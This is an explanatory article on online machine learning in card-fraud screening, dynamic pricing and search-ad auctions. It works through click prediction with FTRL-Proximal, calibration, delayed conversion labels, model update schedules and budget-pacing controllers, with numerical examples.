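# Online learning in fraud detection, dynamic pricing and ad bidding: safety and reliability

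## What is online learning, and why do these systems use it?

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which a program updates its model's parameters as each new example or small batch of examples arrives, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to turn a description of a case into a prediction. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the word "online" comes from the theory of online algorithms, which have to make decisions before all of their input has arrived. The word does not refer to the internet here.

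Companies use online learning, or something close to it, for jobs where data arrive in a stream and conditions shift, such as screening card payments for fraud, setting prices, and running the auctions that decide which ads appear beside search results. These jobs require very many small decisions. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), by Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, describes Google's model for predicting clicks on search ads, which handles well over 100,000 requests a second. People can't check decisions at that rate, and where the model's weights also update automatically, they don't approve each update.

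### Predict, act, observe, update

An online learner repeats one cycle. It makes a prediction, acts on it, records what happened and updates the weights.

When a shopper makes an online card payment, Radar, the fraud screen of the payment company Stripe, estimates the likelihood of fraud from more than 1,000 characteristics of the transaction. It then lets the payment through, blocks it or sends it to an extra security check. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the system, all this takes under 100 milliseconds. Finding out whether the decision was right takes far longer, because that usually depends on the cardholder noticing a strange charge and disputing it. The dispute then becomes a training example. If Radar blocks the payment, nobody may ever find out whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are known only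 for the cases the system let through or sent for review.

Dynamic pricing follows the same loop. A hotel's pricing program estimates how likely a visitor is to book at each of several prices, quotes one of them, records whether the visitor books, and updates its estimates.

For an ad auction the whole cycle fits into two lines of arithmetic, which McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, set out for Google's search ads. A search brings up candidate ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords. An auction then settles which ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. One input to the auction is the estimated probability that the searcher will click. Write x for the list of numbers that describes the query and the ad, and w for the weights. The prediction is

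p = σ(w · x), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The searcher then clicks (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and the simplest method, online gradient descent, changes the weights:

w ← w − η (p − y) x.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and p − y is the error.

Anil and colleagues give the example of an ad for a yarn shop with an estimated click rate of 15.3%. The error is 0.153 − 1 = −0.847 if the searcher clicks and 0.153 if not, so a click raises the prediction about five and a half times as much as a non-click lowers it. As long as searchers click 15.3% of the time, these adjustments cancel on average and the weights stay roughly the same. When searchers' habits change, the adjustments stop cancelling and the weights shift, without anyone having diagnosed the change. This automatic adaptation makes the method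 attractive, but it also makes its behaviour hard to approve in advance.

### Batch retraining and the ground in between

The older approach is to train a model on a batch of historical data, deploy it to production and leave it unchanged. *Turn Up The Bayes, Part 1*, from Sift Science, a company that sells fraud detection, says this generally works well, except that a new type of fraud may emerge after training. The obvious remedy is to retrain more often. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports Stripe's announcement that it trains and evaluates new models daily, and an archived Stripe product page also offers daily retraining. This is quick, but it is still batch retraining. The weights do not change between releases, and engineers can test each finished model against the old one.

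*Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach at Google, where ad models train in two phases. A model first trains on many months of history, which takes a couple of days, typically on 64 to 256 of Google's specialised chips. Once it has caught up, it trains only on data as it streams in. This takes just one to four chips, because the model cannot process data faster than it arrives. A controller program assigns the work in cycles of, for example, an hour and saves a checkpoint (a complete copy of the model's state) at the end of each. This work includes earlier events whose labels have since changed.

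So even a thoroughly online system starts from a large batch job. It also doesn't necessarily update after every click. Anil and colleagues report training steps that each use up to millions of examples. Their system is online because the model goes through the examples once, in chronological order, and continues training as new ones arrive.

Some companies use both online learning and full retraining. In 2018, Sift's fraud models learned online in real time, but the company still had to retrain them frequently to capture the full structure of new fraud patterns (Dadok, 2018, *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*). Small continual updates could follow a rapid shift but apparently could not replace full retraining.

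### Three things that "adaptive" can mean

Vendors call nearly all of these products adaptive, a word that covers three different mechanisms. In the first, the model's weights change, which is learning in the sense above. In the second, the weights stay fixed while the program updates the features, the facts about each case that the model takes as input. In the third, a controller raises or lowers a bid or price to hit a target, which need not involve learning.

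Fraud detection uses both changing weights and refreshed features. The trade directory About Fraud describes consumer profiles in FICO's Falcon platform that update with each transaction. A cardholder who has just bought petrol in another country gets a different score on the next purchase, even if the model's weights have not changed. According to FICO's *Fraud Detection*, when an analyst closes a case as fraud or not fraud, the system automatically uses the outcome to adjust the weights on the predictive features. FICO claims that this improves detection "on the margins" and stops new types of fraud attack, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

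Search advertising uses all three mechanisms together. Google's click models change their weights. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* says that its auto-bidding product, which sets an advertiser's bids to meet a stated goal and budget, is "always training on new data". It also says that changing the target changes the bids immediately without resetting what the system has learned. To raise bids by a tenth, an advertiser can raise the target cost per sale by a tenth. The bids then jump because a controller is responding to a new setting. Google also counts the signals present at the moment of the auction among the inputs to a bid, and these are refreshed features.

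Pricing software can use any of these designs. A program that re-estimates demand after each sale updates its weights. If a fixed demand model takes in tonight's occupancy and competitors' current prices, only its input features change. A rule that undercuts the cheapest competitor by 1% is a controller that does not learn. The price changes in all three cases, so a shopper cannot tell by watching the price which design is in use.

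The distinction matters because fresh features do not make up for stale weights. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, tested this on an ad-ranking model that serves a large real-time bidding system. They froze the weights, kept updating each user's history, and measured how prediction quality changed as the time since training grew from zero to four days. The model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. If the decline continued at that rate, which four days of data cannot establish, a frozen model would lose the entire 0.81% advantage found in their main comparison in a little over two weeks. The company now fine-tunes the model daily on the most recent three days of data, which leaves the weights one to two days behind events. This is frequent batch retraining, and Ploshkin and colleagues suggest that online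 updates might do better.

Two other industrial papers also support keeping models up to date. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) found that numerical summaries of users' histories lose quality only slowly as they age, whereas a six-month-old model checkpoint lost 3.40 points of its measured gain. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a production recommender system, concludes that the serving model's parameters should be updated as often as possible. In all three papers, the builders measured their own systems, and feedback is plentiful in advertising and recommendation. The papers do not show that a fraud model, which gets few labels and gets them late, would gain as much.

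### Concept drift

A model with frozen weights becomes outdated because of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts. Anil and colleagues point out that, unlike a correct translation, a 15.3% click rate is not permanently true. The same query and ad may have a different rate next month.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) sorts drift by how the change happens. Sudden drift has a precise date, and the standard example is the change in consumer behaviour when COVID-19 arrived. In gradual drift, the new pattern becomes more common until it is the main one. Incremental drift passes through intermediate patterns with no clear boundary between old and new, and recurrent drift brings back a pattern that had gone away. These categories can overlap. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives card fraud as an example of incremental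 drift. As customers receive cards with a new kind of chip, new types of fraud spread, until everyone has the new card and the drift stops. But old and new fraud coexist during the changeover, and the new share grows, which sounds at least as much like gradual drift.

Engineers need to compare how fast the data changes with how fast the learner can adapt. A high learning rate lets the learner adapt quickly to a sudden change but also makes it react to noise, while a low rate gives steadier predictions that lag behind. Some changes end before any learner could adapt to them. For example, a weekend sale may end before all the resulting purchases have been recorded. Google therefore lets advertisers enter a "seasonality adjustment", a forecast of how much the conversion rate (the share of clicks that lead to a sale) will rise on given dates.

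### Regret

Theorists judge an online learner by its regret: the total reward lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and the name to John Milnor in the same year. For T rounds, with r_t(a) the reward that action a would have brought in round t and a_t the action the learner took,

R_T = max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t), with both sums running from t = 1 to T.

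Suppose a seller can quote $20 or $30, has no costs, and meets five customers.

| Customer | Most they would pay | Revenue at $20 | Revenue at $30 | Price quoted | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $20 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $25 | $20 | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| 3 | $32 | $20 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 4 | $22 | $20 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| 5 | $31 | $20 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | | $100 | $90 | | $90 |

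The best fixed price was $20, which would have brought in $100. The seller earned $90, so the regret is $10, or $2 a round. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Some algorithms are proven to achieve this even when an adversary picks the rewards.

The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares the learner with only one fixed choice. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) gives the formula for a stricter comparison, dynamic regret, in which the benchmark may change every round. A seller who had quoted the better price to each customer would have earned $130, so the dynamic regret here is $40. When demand drifts, the best fixed price over a whole year may be a poor one in most months, and a learner can match it and still do badly. Regret also covers only the reward that the company chose to measure,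 so the table leaves out a customer's annoyance at paying $30.

### What the learner never finds out

To fill in that table one has to know what every customer would have paid. A learner with full feedback does get this sort of information: after each round it receives the reward of every action, including those it passed over. The textbook model in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* works this way. The seller has only bandit feedback, the result of the action taken and never of the alternatives. (The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit: a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about the others.)

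The difference is large even over five rounds. Assume that anyone who pays $30 would also have paid $20. From its own records the seller can then work out that a constant $20 would have earned either $80 or $100, depending on customer 2, who walked away. A constant $30 would have earned anything from $30 to $120, depending on customers 1, 4 and 5, who were never asked for that much. So the seller's regret lies somewhere between −$10 and $30, and the records cannot narrow it further. (It can be negative because a lucky sequence of switches may beat both fixed prices.)

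A system can have both kinds of feedback at once. When a searcher clicks on an ad, the system can compute the error its click model would have made with any other weights, so it has full feedback for predicting clicks on displayed ads. But it has only bandit feedback for choosing ads, because no one knows whether a different ad in that position would have been clicked.

The solution is exploration, which means choosing an action that looks worse now to learn from its result. The seller occasionally quotes $30 even though $20 looks safer, or a search engine gives a slot to a new ad with no record. A fraud team could let a few suspicious payments through to see which turn out to be honest. In each case someone bears the losses from exploring, and it is not always the company that benefits from what is learned.

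| | One card payment | One price quote | One search-ad auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the decision | Under 100 milliseconds at Stripe | From a page load to hours, depending on how often the seller reprices | A fraction of a second |
| Wait for the result | Often weeks, until a cardholder disputes the charge | Seconds to days for a sale, longer for a return | Seconds or minutes for a click, often days for a purchase |
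| What nobody sees | Whether a blocked payment was honest | Whether the customer would have bought at another price | Whether an ad left out would have earned a click |
| Who bears an error | The merchant or bank if fraud gets through, the shopper and merchant if an honest payment fails | The customer who overpays or goes without, the seller who undercharges | The advertiser who pays for poor clicks, the searcher, the search company |

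Small error rates can still affect many people. Stripe estimates that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. At these rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about 1,000 legitimate payments.

### Every update is a change to a live system

An engineer at a payment company might want the fraud model to give more weight to a mismatch between the cardholder's name and email address. In a well-run company, a colleague would review the change and someone would approve it before it affected real payments. An online learner can make the same change overnight, with the same effect on customers and without anyone's approval, because last week's disputed payments happened to include more of these mismatches.

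Approving a learning rule seems to cover its later updates when the possible results are few and known in advance, as with a thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off. But Google's click model has billions of weights, and their eventual values depend on data that did not exist when anyone approved the rule. Reviewing each update by hand is impractical too, because on the hourly cycle that Kurian and colleagues give as an example, a single model would produce 8,760 checkpoints a year.

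Their system does stop and wait for someone to intervene when training hits what they call a permanent error, such as an invalid configuration or a number too large for the machine to represent. But these faults all prevent training from continuing, and a model that trains smoothly towards a bad answer would cause none of them.

When updates are slower, a person can check them before deployment. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system built on a language model that revises its own knowledge based on outcomes. In production, these revisions go through an optional human review before they take effect, but the published experiments ran fully automatically.

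## How does a search-ad system learn to predict clicks?

Advertisers in a search auction usually pay only when someone clicks. A bid of $1.40 a click can therefore be worth less to the search company than a bid of $1.00 if searchers click the cheaper ad often enough. To compare the bids, the company needs the probability of a click, which it uses to convert each price per click into an expected amount per display. *CTR Prediction on Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset* (2025) gives the usual rule, which ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate.

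### Why the auction needs a probability

The yarn shop in the example by Anil and colleagues has an estimated click rate of 15.3%, and a competitor has an estimated rate of 10.4%. Suppose both estimates are correct, the yarn shop bids $1.00 a click, the competitor bids $1.40, and there is only one slot. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. The table shows what happens when the model gets one or both rates wrong.

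| Model's predictions | Shop 1: bid × rate | Shop 2: bid × rate | Winner | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct (15.3% and 10.4%) | $0.153 | $0.146 | Shop 1 | $0.95 |
| Shop 1 predicted 10% too low | $0.138 | $0.146 | Shop 2 | $1.32 |
| Shop 2 predicted 4% too high | $0.153 | $0.151 | Shop 1 | $0.99 |
| Both predicted 10% too low | $0.138 | $0.131 | Shop 1 | $0.95 |

If the model underestimates shop 1's click rate by 10%, shop 2 wins the slot. Searchers then see the ad they are less likely to want, and the search company earns about $138 per thousand displays instead of $146. If the model overestimates shop 2's click rate by 4%, shop 1 still wins but pays 4% more per click.

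If both predictions are off by the same percentage, the winner and the price don't change. But the error can still affect whether an ad appears at all, because search companies often show no ad, and to decide this they have to compare an ad's value with that of an empty slot. With a minimum score of $0.14, shop 1's ad would appear if the predictions were correct but not if both were 10% too low. The auction therefore needs calibration as well as the right ranking, meaning that the predicted probabilities must agree with the observed frequencies.

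Unlike this auction, real ones fill several positions. Microsoft's Bing also ranks ads on factors other than bid and click rate, according to *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (Iyer, Acharya and colleagues, 2018).

### FTRL-Proximal, one update at a time

Online gradient descent, the method in the previous section, uses one learning rate for every weight and almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. Both were problems for Google in 2013. McMahan and colleagues describe models with billions of possible features, such as particular words in a query, though any one example contains only hundreds of them. In some models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples. Google copied the trained models to many data centres, so every useless weight took up memory in each one.

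A search-ad system can learn to predict clicks with an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal, short for "Follow The (Proximally) Regularized Leader". At each step, it picks the weights that best fit all the gradients so far, with one penalty for moving far from earlier weights and another, the L1 penalty, for nonzero weights. Without the L1 penalty, it produces the same weights as online gradient descent.

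The algorithm also gives each weight its own learning rate. McMahan and colleagues explain the reason with ten coins, whose chances of heads a single model has to learn. If someone flips the first coin a thousand times and the second coin twice, the estimate for the first should barely move on the next flip, while the estimate for the second should still move a lot. A single learning rate that shrinks with every flip of any coin would slow learning about the second coin before there was any evidence on it. The rate for weight i is therefore

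η_i = α / (β + √n_i),

where n_i is the sum of the squared gradients that this weight has received so far. The engineers choose α and β. Common features build up a large n and settle down, while rare ones stay responsive.

For each feature, the program stores n_i and a second number, z_i, which is an adjusted running total of the gradients. It does not need to store the weight. One round goes as follows.

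1. The learner receives a description x of the query and ad, and finds the features in it that are not zero.
2. It computes each of their weights. If |z_i| ≤ λ1, the weight is exactly 0. Otherwise w_i = −(z_i − sgn(z_i) λ1) / ((β + √n_i)/α + λ2), where sgn(z_i) is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of z_i.
3. It predicts p = σ(w · x) and observes the label y.
4. It computes the gradient g_i = (p − y) x_i.
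5. It computes s_i = (√(n_i + g_i²) − √n_i)/α, adds g_i − s_i w_i to z_i, and adds g_i² to n_i.

A feature gets a nonzero weight only when the absolute value of its adjusted gradient total exceeds the L1 threshold, λ1, so weak or contradictory evidence leaves the weight at zero. The constant λ2 shrinks all weights without setting any to zero. The term s_i w_i prevents each fall in the learning rate from shrinking the weight already learned.

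Take one feature with x = 1, and set α = 0.5, β = 1, λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0. At the start z and n are both 0, so the weight is 0 and the prediction is 0.50. The searcher clicks. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which makes z = −0.5 and n = 0.25. Since 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.1, the feature now gets a weight:

w = −(−0.5 + 0.1) / ((1 + 0.5)/0.5) = 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133.

The next prediction is σ(0.133) ≈ 0.533. Suppose the next searcher does not click. The gradient is 0.533, s is about 0.462, and z becomes −0.5 + 0.533 − 0.462 × 0.133 ≈ −0.028. The magnitude of z is now below the threshold, so the weight returns to exactly zero and the prediction to 0.50. But n has risen to about 0.53, so later examples will move this weight less.

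In tests at Google, McMahan and colleagues found that giving each weight its own learning rate, instead of using a single shared rate, reduced ranking errors by 11.2%. They considered a 1% reduction large. They measured these errors as the shortfall from a perfect AUC, where AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The threshold also did better than the simpler rule of ignoring each feature until it had appeared a certain number of times. At equal accuracy, that rule left the model with more than three times as many nonzero weights.

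The stored totals also give a rough measure of how far one more click could shift a prediction. A feature with a small n has a high learning rate, and the measure is the sum of the learning rates of the features in the example. McMahan and colleagues suggest using this measure to control how much the system explores.

By 2022 Google had replaced this model with a deep neural network, but Anil and colleagues still set its step sizes with AdaGrad, which likewise shrinks them as squared gradients accumulate. They found that schedules with a planned end point worked worse, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an online model will take.

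### Keeping the probabilities honest

Some miscalibration arises because most ads go unclicked, and engineers discard many of the non-clicks from the training data to save computing time. If the true click rate is 2% and the training data keep every click but only a tenth of the non-clicks, clicks make up about 17% of what remains. A model trained on these data without correction would badly overpredict clicks. McMahan and colleagues therefore weight each retained non-click by 1/r, where r is the fraction of non-clicks kept, so each would count as ten in this example. ByteDance's system, described in *Monolith*, instead corrects the predictions when it serves them. Either correction must match the sampling rate exactly. If an engineer changed the rate in the sampling or the correction but not both, every prediction would shift, even if the learning algorithm worked perfectly.

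Missing features and wrong modelling assumptions cause further errors. Google's 2013 system dealt with these in a calibration layer, a separate step that compares predicted with observed click rates on a slice of the data and corrects the difference. The simplest correction replaces the predicted rate p with γp^κ, with γ and κ fitted to the data. A more flexible version fits a rising curve made of straight pieces, which reduced the bias at both the high and low ends of the range of predictions. McMahan and colleagues say they could not guarantee in theory that either correction would work without strong additional assumptions, because the predictions influence which ads appear and so which clicks the system records.

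Average calibration can also hide errors. A model that predicts a 10% click rate for two equally common ads whose true rates are 5% and 15% is right on average but wrong about both ads. Anil and colleagues address this with bias constraints. These add a term to the training objective that pushes the average gap between label and prediction towards zero within chosen groups of examples, such as all ads with a predicted rate in a certain range. This cut the variance of the bias across such groups by more than half.

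They also applied the constraints to unusual placements, such as a popular ad at the bottom of the page. Good ads normally appear near the top, so one model can wrongly attribute their clicks to the position, while another might correctly attribute them to the ads themselves. Both would make the same predictions for ordinary pages, but the first would undervalue good ads lower down and show fewer of them.

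This is one reason training the same model twice can lead to different auction results. Anil and colleagues report that two copies with the same design, settings and data can differ by as much as 20% in their predictions for individual ads, even though their average accuracy is the same. In the yarn example, a 5% error in shop 1's rate is enough to change the winner. Replacing a function inside the network with a smoother one reduced the difference to below 10%. In a separate test, two retrained copies differed in how many ads appeared above the search results, and bias constraints reduced that difference by 85%. Even with these improvements, the auction may not behave exactly as before if a company rebuilds a damaged model from its logs.

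### Sales that arrive days after the click

Many advertisers care less about clicks than about conversions, the purchases or sign-ups that follow, and some pay only for these. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, note that a conversion may come hours or weeks after the first interaction. So if no purchase has been recorded an hour after a click, the person may still buy later or may never buy.

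*MTL-MHOL* (2026) points out that labels recorded early can miss sales but cannot include false ones, so a model trained on them learns to predict too few conversions. The learner can wait until the labels are complete, but by then the data describe last week's or last month's customers.

*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) compares two ways to train a model for a related task, predicting how much money a click will bring in. One model updated daily and used only complete labels, after a seven-day wait. The other updated as each purchase took place and learned from the incomplete totals. The second ranked clicks significantly better by AUC, so fresh data helped ranking more than complete labels did. But the paper also warns that training on incomplete totals leads to severe underestimates. AUC doesn't reflect these because it depends only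 on the order of the predictions, but they would immediately affect an auction that multiplies predicted values by bids.

A better option is to train on early labels and correct for the sales still to come. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe such a method at Kwai, a video service run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. For a click with features x, let o be a short observation window, such as an hour, and v the full window, which is 30 days. Then

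p_o(x) = p_v(x) × F(o | x).

Here p_o is the probability of a conversion within the short window, p_v is the probability within the full window, and F is the share of eventual conversions that arrive within the short window.

In Kwai's test data, 0.64% of clicks led to a conversion within 30 days. Suppose a quarter of those conversions came in the first hour. A naive learner trained on first-hour conversions would predict a rate of 0.16%, four times too low. The corrected learner multiplies its 30-day prediction by 0.25 and compares the result with the first-hour conversion rate. If its 30-day prediction is 0.64%, the two match on average and the weights stay the same.

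F is hard to estimate from the hourly labels alone, because few conversions could mean either that few people will buy or that buyers are slow. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the delays from a second stream, the conversions as they arrive. That stream is also biased. If traffic doubled this morning, today's arrivals will include unusually many quick purchases because there were so many recent clicks. To correct for this, the method accounts for how many conversions the system expected from the clicks of each earlier period. Late conversions directly update only the delay estimate, not the main model.

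The team tested this against Kwai's existing system on 10% of live traffic for eight days, and counted conversions only after the full 30-day window had closed. The ratio of predicted to observed conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990, where 1 would be perfect, and conversions rose by about 2%. The existing system already corrected for late sales, so the comparison was fairly demanding. But the company was testing its own product, and the live test covered all the changes together.

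The method also assumes that delays stay roughly stable within each group of similar clicks, which may not hold during a flash sale. If half of the eventual buyers purchased within an hour instead of the usual quarter, the one-hour rate would double to 0.32%. A learner that still used the old share would infer a 30-day rate of 1.28%, twice the true figure, and automated bidders that relied on it would overpay until the learner corrected its estimate of F.

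Another correction, which *MTL-MHOL* uses as a benchmark, changes how much each training example counts to make up for the missing conversions. It helps only when a meaningful share of the labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues estimate how a late label would have changed the model's parameters and apply that change without retraining from scratch. None of these corrections removes the uncertainty about whether a click from an hour ago will lead to a conversion. Even a recorded conversion may not be final. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) studies purchases on the shopping site Taobao, where a refund may follow the sale, so the label can change twice.

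### Update the old model or train a new one?

A company can keep its model current by updating the existing one or by regularly training a new one from scratch. Iyer and colleagues compared these options on Bing's search ads in 2018. Their "online" system actually updated the model in daily batches, making a few passes over about two million new examples each day. It changed only the model's final layer and kept the decision trees that supplied that layer's inputs fixed.

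To keep one odd day from overwriting months of learning, they either stopped training early or penalised large movements. The second method minimises

(loss on today's data) + (λ/2) ‖w − w_previous‖²,

where w_previous is the previous day's set of weights. A large λ keeps the model close to its previous state, and a small one lets today's data dominate. Stopping early gave almost the same result when the learning rate, the number of passes and λ multiplied to 1, provided that the rate and number of passes were small. Five to ten passes worked best, while 50 or more made the model fit the day's data too closely and perform worse on the next day.

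The rival approach trained a new model every day on the previous week's data. The incremental model beat it on several days, and the retrained model suffered two sharp drops in quality when the data shifted. Iyer and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is more robust, citing Labor Day, when people search for different things. A model retrained on a week that includes the holiday learns search patterns that end soon after it.

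The incremental model had learned from months of data and the retrained model from only one week, so the longer history may explain much of the advantage. Retraining on three months of data would have made the comparison fairer. Iyer and colleagues argue that the effect would be stronger with corrupted data, but the drops they show came from changes in the distribution, and they did not report a separate test with deliberate corruption. Small updates limit the damage from one bad day, but if a fault lasts for weeks, a slow-learning model will still absorb it and then take a long time to recover. The team added automatic checks on data and model quality and kept earlier snapshots for rollback.

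Another of their results suggests that frequent updates are not always urgent. An incremental model that had stopped updating more than two months before the test kept most of its advantage over a fixed baseline. It even beat a model trained from scratch on one week of data from about a month before the test.

ByteDance's engineers kept their model much more up to date. *Monolith* describes a system that sends changed parameters to the live model every minute or so. It sends only the entries for users and items that appeared in recent data, since copying a model of several terabytes would take too long. The dense layers, which all predictions share, update once a day. The live model therefore combines parameters of different ages, but the engineers saw no obvious loss of quality from this.

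In a simulation on a public set of ad clicks, shortening the interval between updates from five hours to 30 minutes raised AUC from 79.66% to 79.80%. Hourly updates achieved most of that gain, with an AUC of 79.78%. A model without online updates had an AUC of about 79.4%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training. This gain is far larger than the one in the simulation, and it is hard to say how much of it came from updating every minute without knowing how stale the batch model was.

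The engineers accepted weaker protection against crashes in exchange for this speed. They had expected to need frequent backups of the training servers, but found almost no loss in quality with daily backups. They assumed 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. At that rate, one server fails about every ten days and loses a day of learning, which affects 15,000 of 15 million daily users.

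This reasoning works for machines that break independently, but not for a fault that hits all of them at once, such as a broken data feed. The effects of such a fault could reach users within minutes, while the last good backup might be a day old. Google's ad platform uses the opposite approach. Kurian and colleagues report that its controller halts every part of the training pipeline before it saves a checkpoint. If any component fails, the controller saves nothing, goes back to the last complete checkpoint and repeats the work, so that the model trains on each event exactly once. This protects the model from lost or duplicated data, but not from data that were wrong to begin with.

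### How often ad models update now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe different schedules for updating models. Google's platform, which trains thousands of ad models a year, uses the continuous training described earlier. Kwai updates its conversion model every hour, and each update takes 29 minutes, 25 to prepare the data and four to train the model. *GRAB* (2026) describes an ad-click model that is trained offline and released every hour. The company whose model Ploshkin and colleagues studied fine-tunes it only once a day, even though fine-tuning takes little computation compared with serving predictions.

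Some companies update different parts of their systems at different rates. The search-ad system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* recomputes its summary of a person's history, one of the model's inputs, whenever that person clicks an ad. The engineers chose not to recompute it after every event because the summaries go out of date slowly and doing so would take much more computing.

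Recommendation systems, which face a similar prediction problem, sometimes update their models more often. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that trains on a stream of user actions, after filtering out fraud and bots, and sends a new checkpoint to the live service every ten minutes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes making small adjustments to the model on the serving machines. Every hour, those machines also take a full set of parameters from the central training system, to keep the local adjustments from accumulating and making the models drift.

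## How do automated bidders spend a budget, and why can they become unstable?

Click and conversion models estimate what an ad slot is worth to an advertiser. A second program, the auto-bidder, turns that estimate into a bid.

### What the advertiser hands over

An advertiser who uses auto-bidding sets a budget, a target or both, and leaves the individual bids to software. A typical instruction is to get as many purchases as possible for at most $2 each. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the software's work into three tasks: predicting how likely a click is to lead to a purchase, forecasting how many clicks each bid would win and at what price, and then choosing the bids. According to *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022), all major ad platforms offer such a service, and nearly all advertisers on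 mature platforms use one.

These targets are attractive partly because advertisers can check them. A report shows total spending and total purchases, but nobody outside the auction can easily verify that a bid was the most profitable one available.

But a target for the average return can justify individual purchases that lose money. In an example by Paes Leme and colleagues, a bidder that bids exactly what each item is worth wins $8 of value for $7. If it raises all its bids by a sixth, it also wins an item worth $7 for $8. It now has $15 of value for $15, which is more value than before and still meets a target of one dollar of value per dollar spent, so it buys the second item despite the loss.

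### Spending a budget one auction at a time

A bidder with a budget has a different problem, because it must decide whether to spend now or wait for a better opportunity. The adaptive pacing rule that Balseiro and Gur introduced in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* handles this with a single number, μ. Pacing means adjusting bids over time so that a budget lasts for its intended period. For an ad worth v, the software bids

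b = v / (1 + μ),

or whatever remains of the budget if that is less. After the auction it updates

μ ← μ + ε (z − ρ).

Here z is the payment, which is zero if the bidder loses the auction, and ρ is the target spend per auction, or the budget divided by the number of auctions. The step size ε sets how strongly the bidder reacts, and the software keeps μ between zero and an upper limit.

One can read μ as the added cost of spending a dollar now, since that dollar will not be available later. At μ = 0.5, the bidder treats every dollar it spends as if it cost $1.50.

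Suppose an ad is worth $3, μ is 0.5, the step is 0.1 and the target is $1 per auction. The bid is 3/1.5 = $2. The bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, $1.60, which is $0.60 over target. μ therefore rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.56, and the next bid for a $3 ad is about $1.92. If that bid loses, μ falls to 0.46 and the next bid for a $3 ad rises to about $2.05.

*Where the Bidding Never Stops* (Simmons, 2019), a Stanford business school article about the research, summarizes the rule as bidding lower after a win and higher after a loss. This is nearly right, but a win for less than $1 would also raise the next bid.

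The rule is closely related to the click model's update. Gaitonde and colleagues interpret it as stochastic gradient descent, so the controller is also an online learner, with one parameter instead of billions. It needs no deliberate exploration either, because the update requires only the amount the bidder paid, which the bidder always sees.

The rule also limits how early a bidder can run out of money. If no ad is worth more than $3 and the upper limit on μ is 2, the bidder in the example exhausts its budget at most 23 auctions before the end, whether the campaign has a thousand auctions or a million.

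Traffic and competition vary over the day, so spending evenly across auctions may be a poor plan. In *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues describe a common extension of the basic loop, which first learns a target spending schedule from past data and then runs a controller to track it. An advertiser may also set both a budget and a target return, each with its own controller. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) compares three ways to combine them: apply one after the other, run both and use the lower bid, or optimise the two together.

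### When the reported sales are wrong

Suppose a fault in the shop's tracking code doubles the recorded value of every sale, and the bidder's estimate for the next ad rises from $3 to $6. With μ at 0.56, the bid immediately doubles from $1.92 to $3.85.

The bid returns to $1.92 only when μ reaches 2.12, and only overspending can raise μ. Each dollar spent above target adds 0.1 to μ, so the bidder must overspend by $15.60 in total, which takes 26 auctions if it keeps winning at $1.60. When someone repairs the tracking, the estimate drops back to $3 while μ is still 2.12, so the bid falls to $0.96 and the bidder misses auctions it should have won.

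The upper limit on μ can make things worse. A limit of 2 is high enough for ads worth up to $3, but the lowest possible bid for an ad recorded at $6 would be $2, so the bidder could keep spending twice its target until the money ran out. The total budget would still cap the loss if the cap worked, but overspending incidents at Meta have shown that it may not.

Budget pacing can recover from the doubled values because it compares the target with actual payments, which the fault does not affect. A controller with a target return cannot, because the fault changes the return it measures. If the tracking code counts every purchase twice, a controller set to pay at most $2 per purchase will raise its bids until the recorded cost is $2 and the true cost is $4. It then stops adjusting because its data show that it has met the target.

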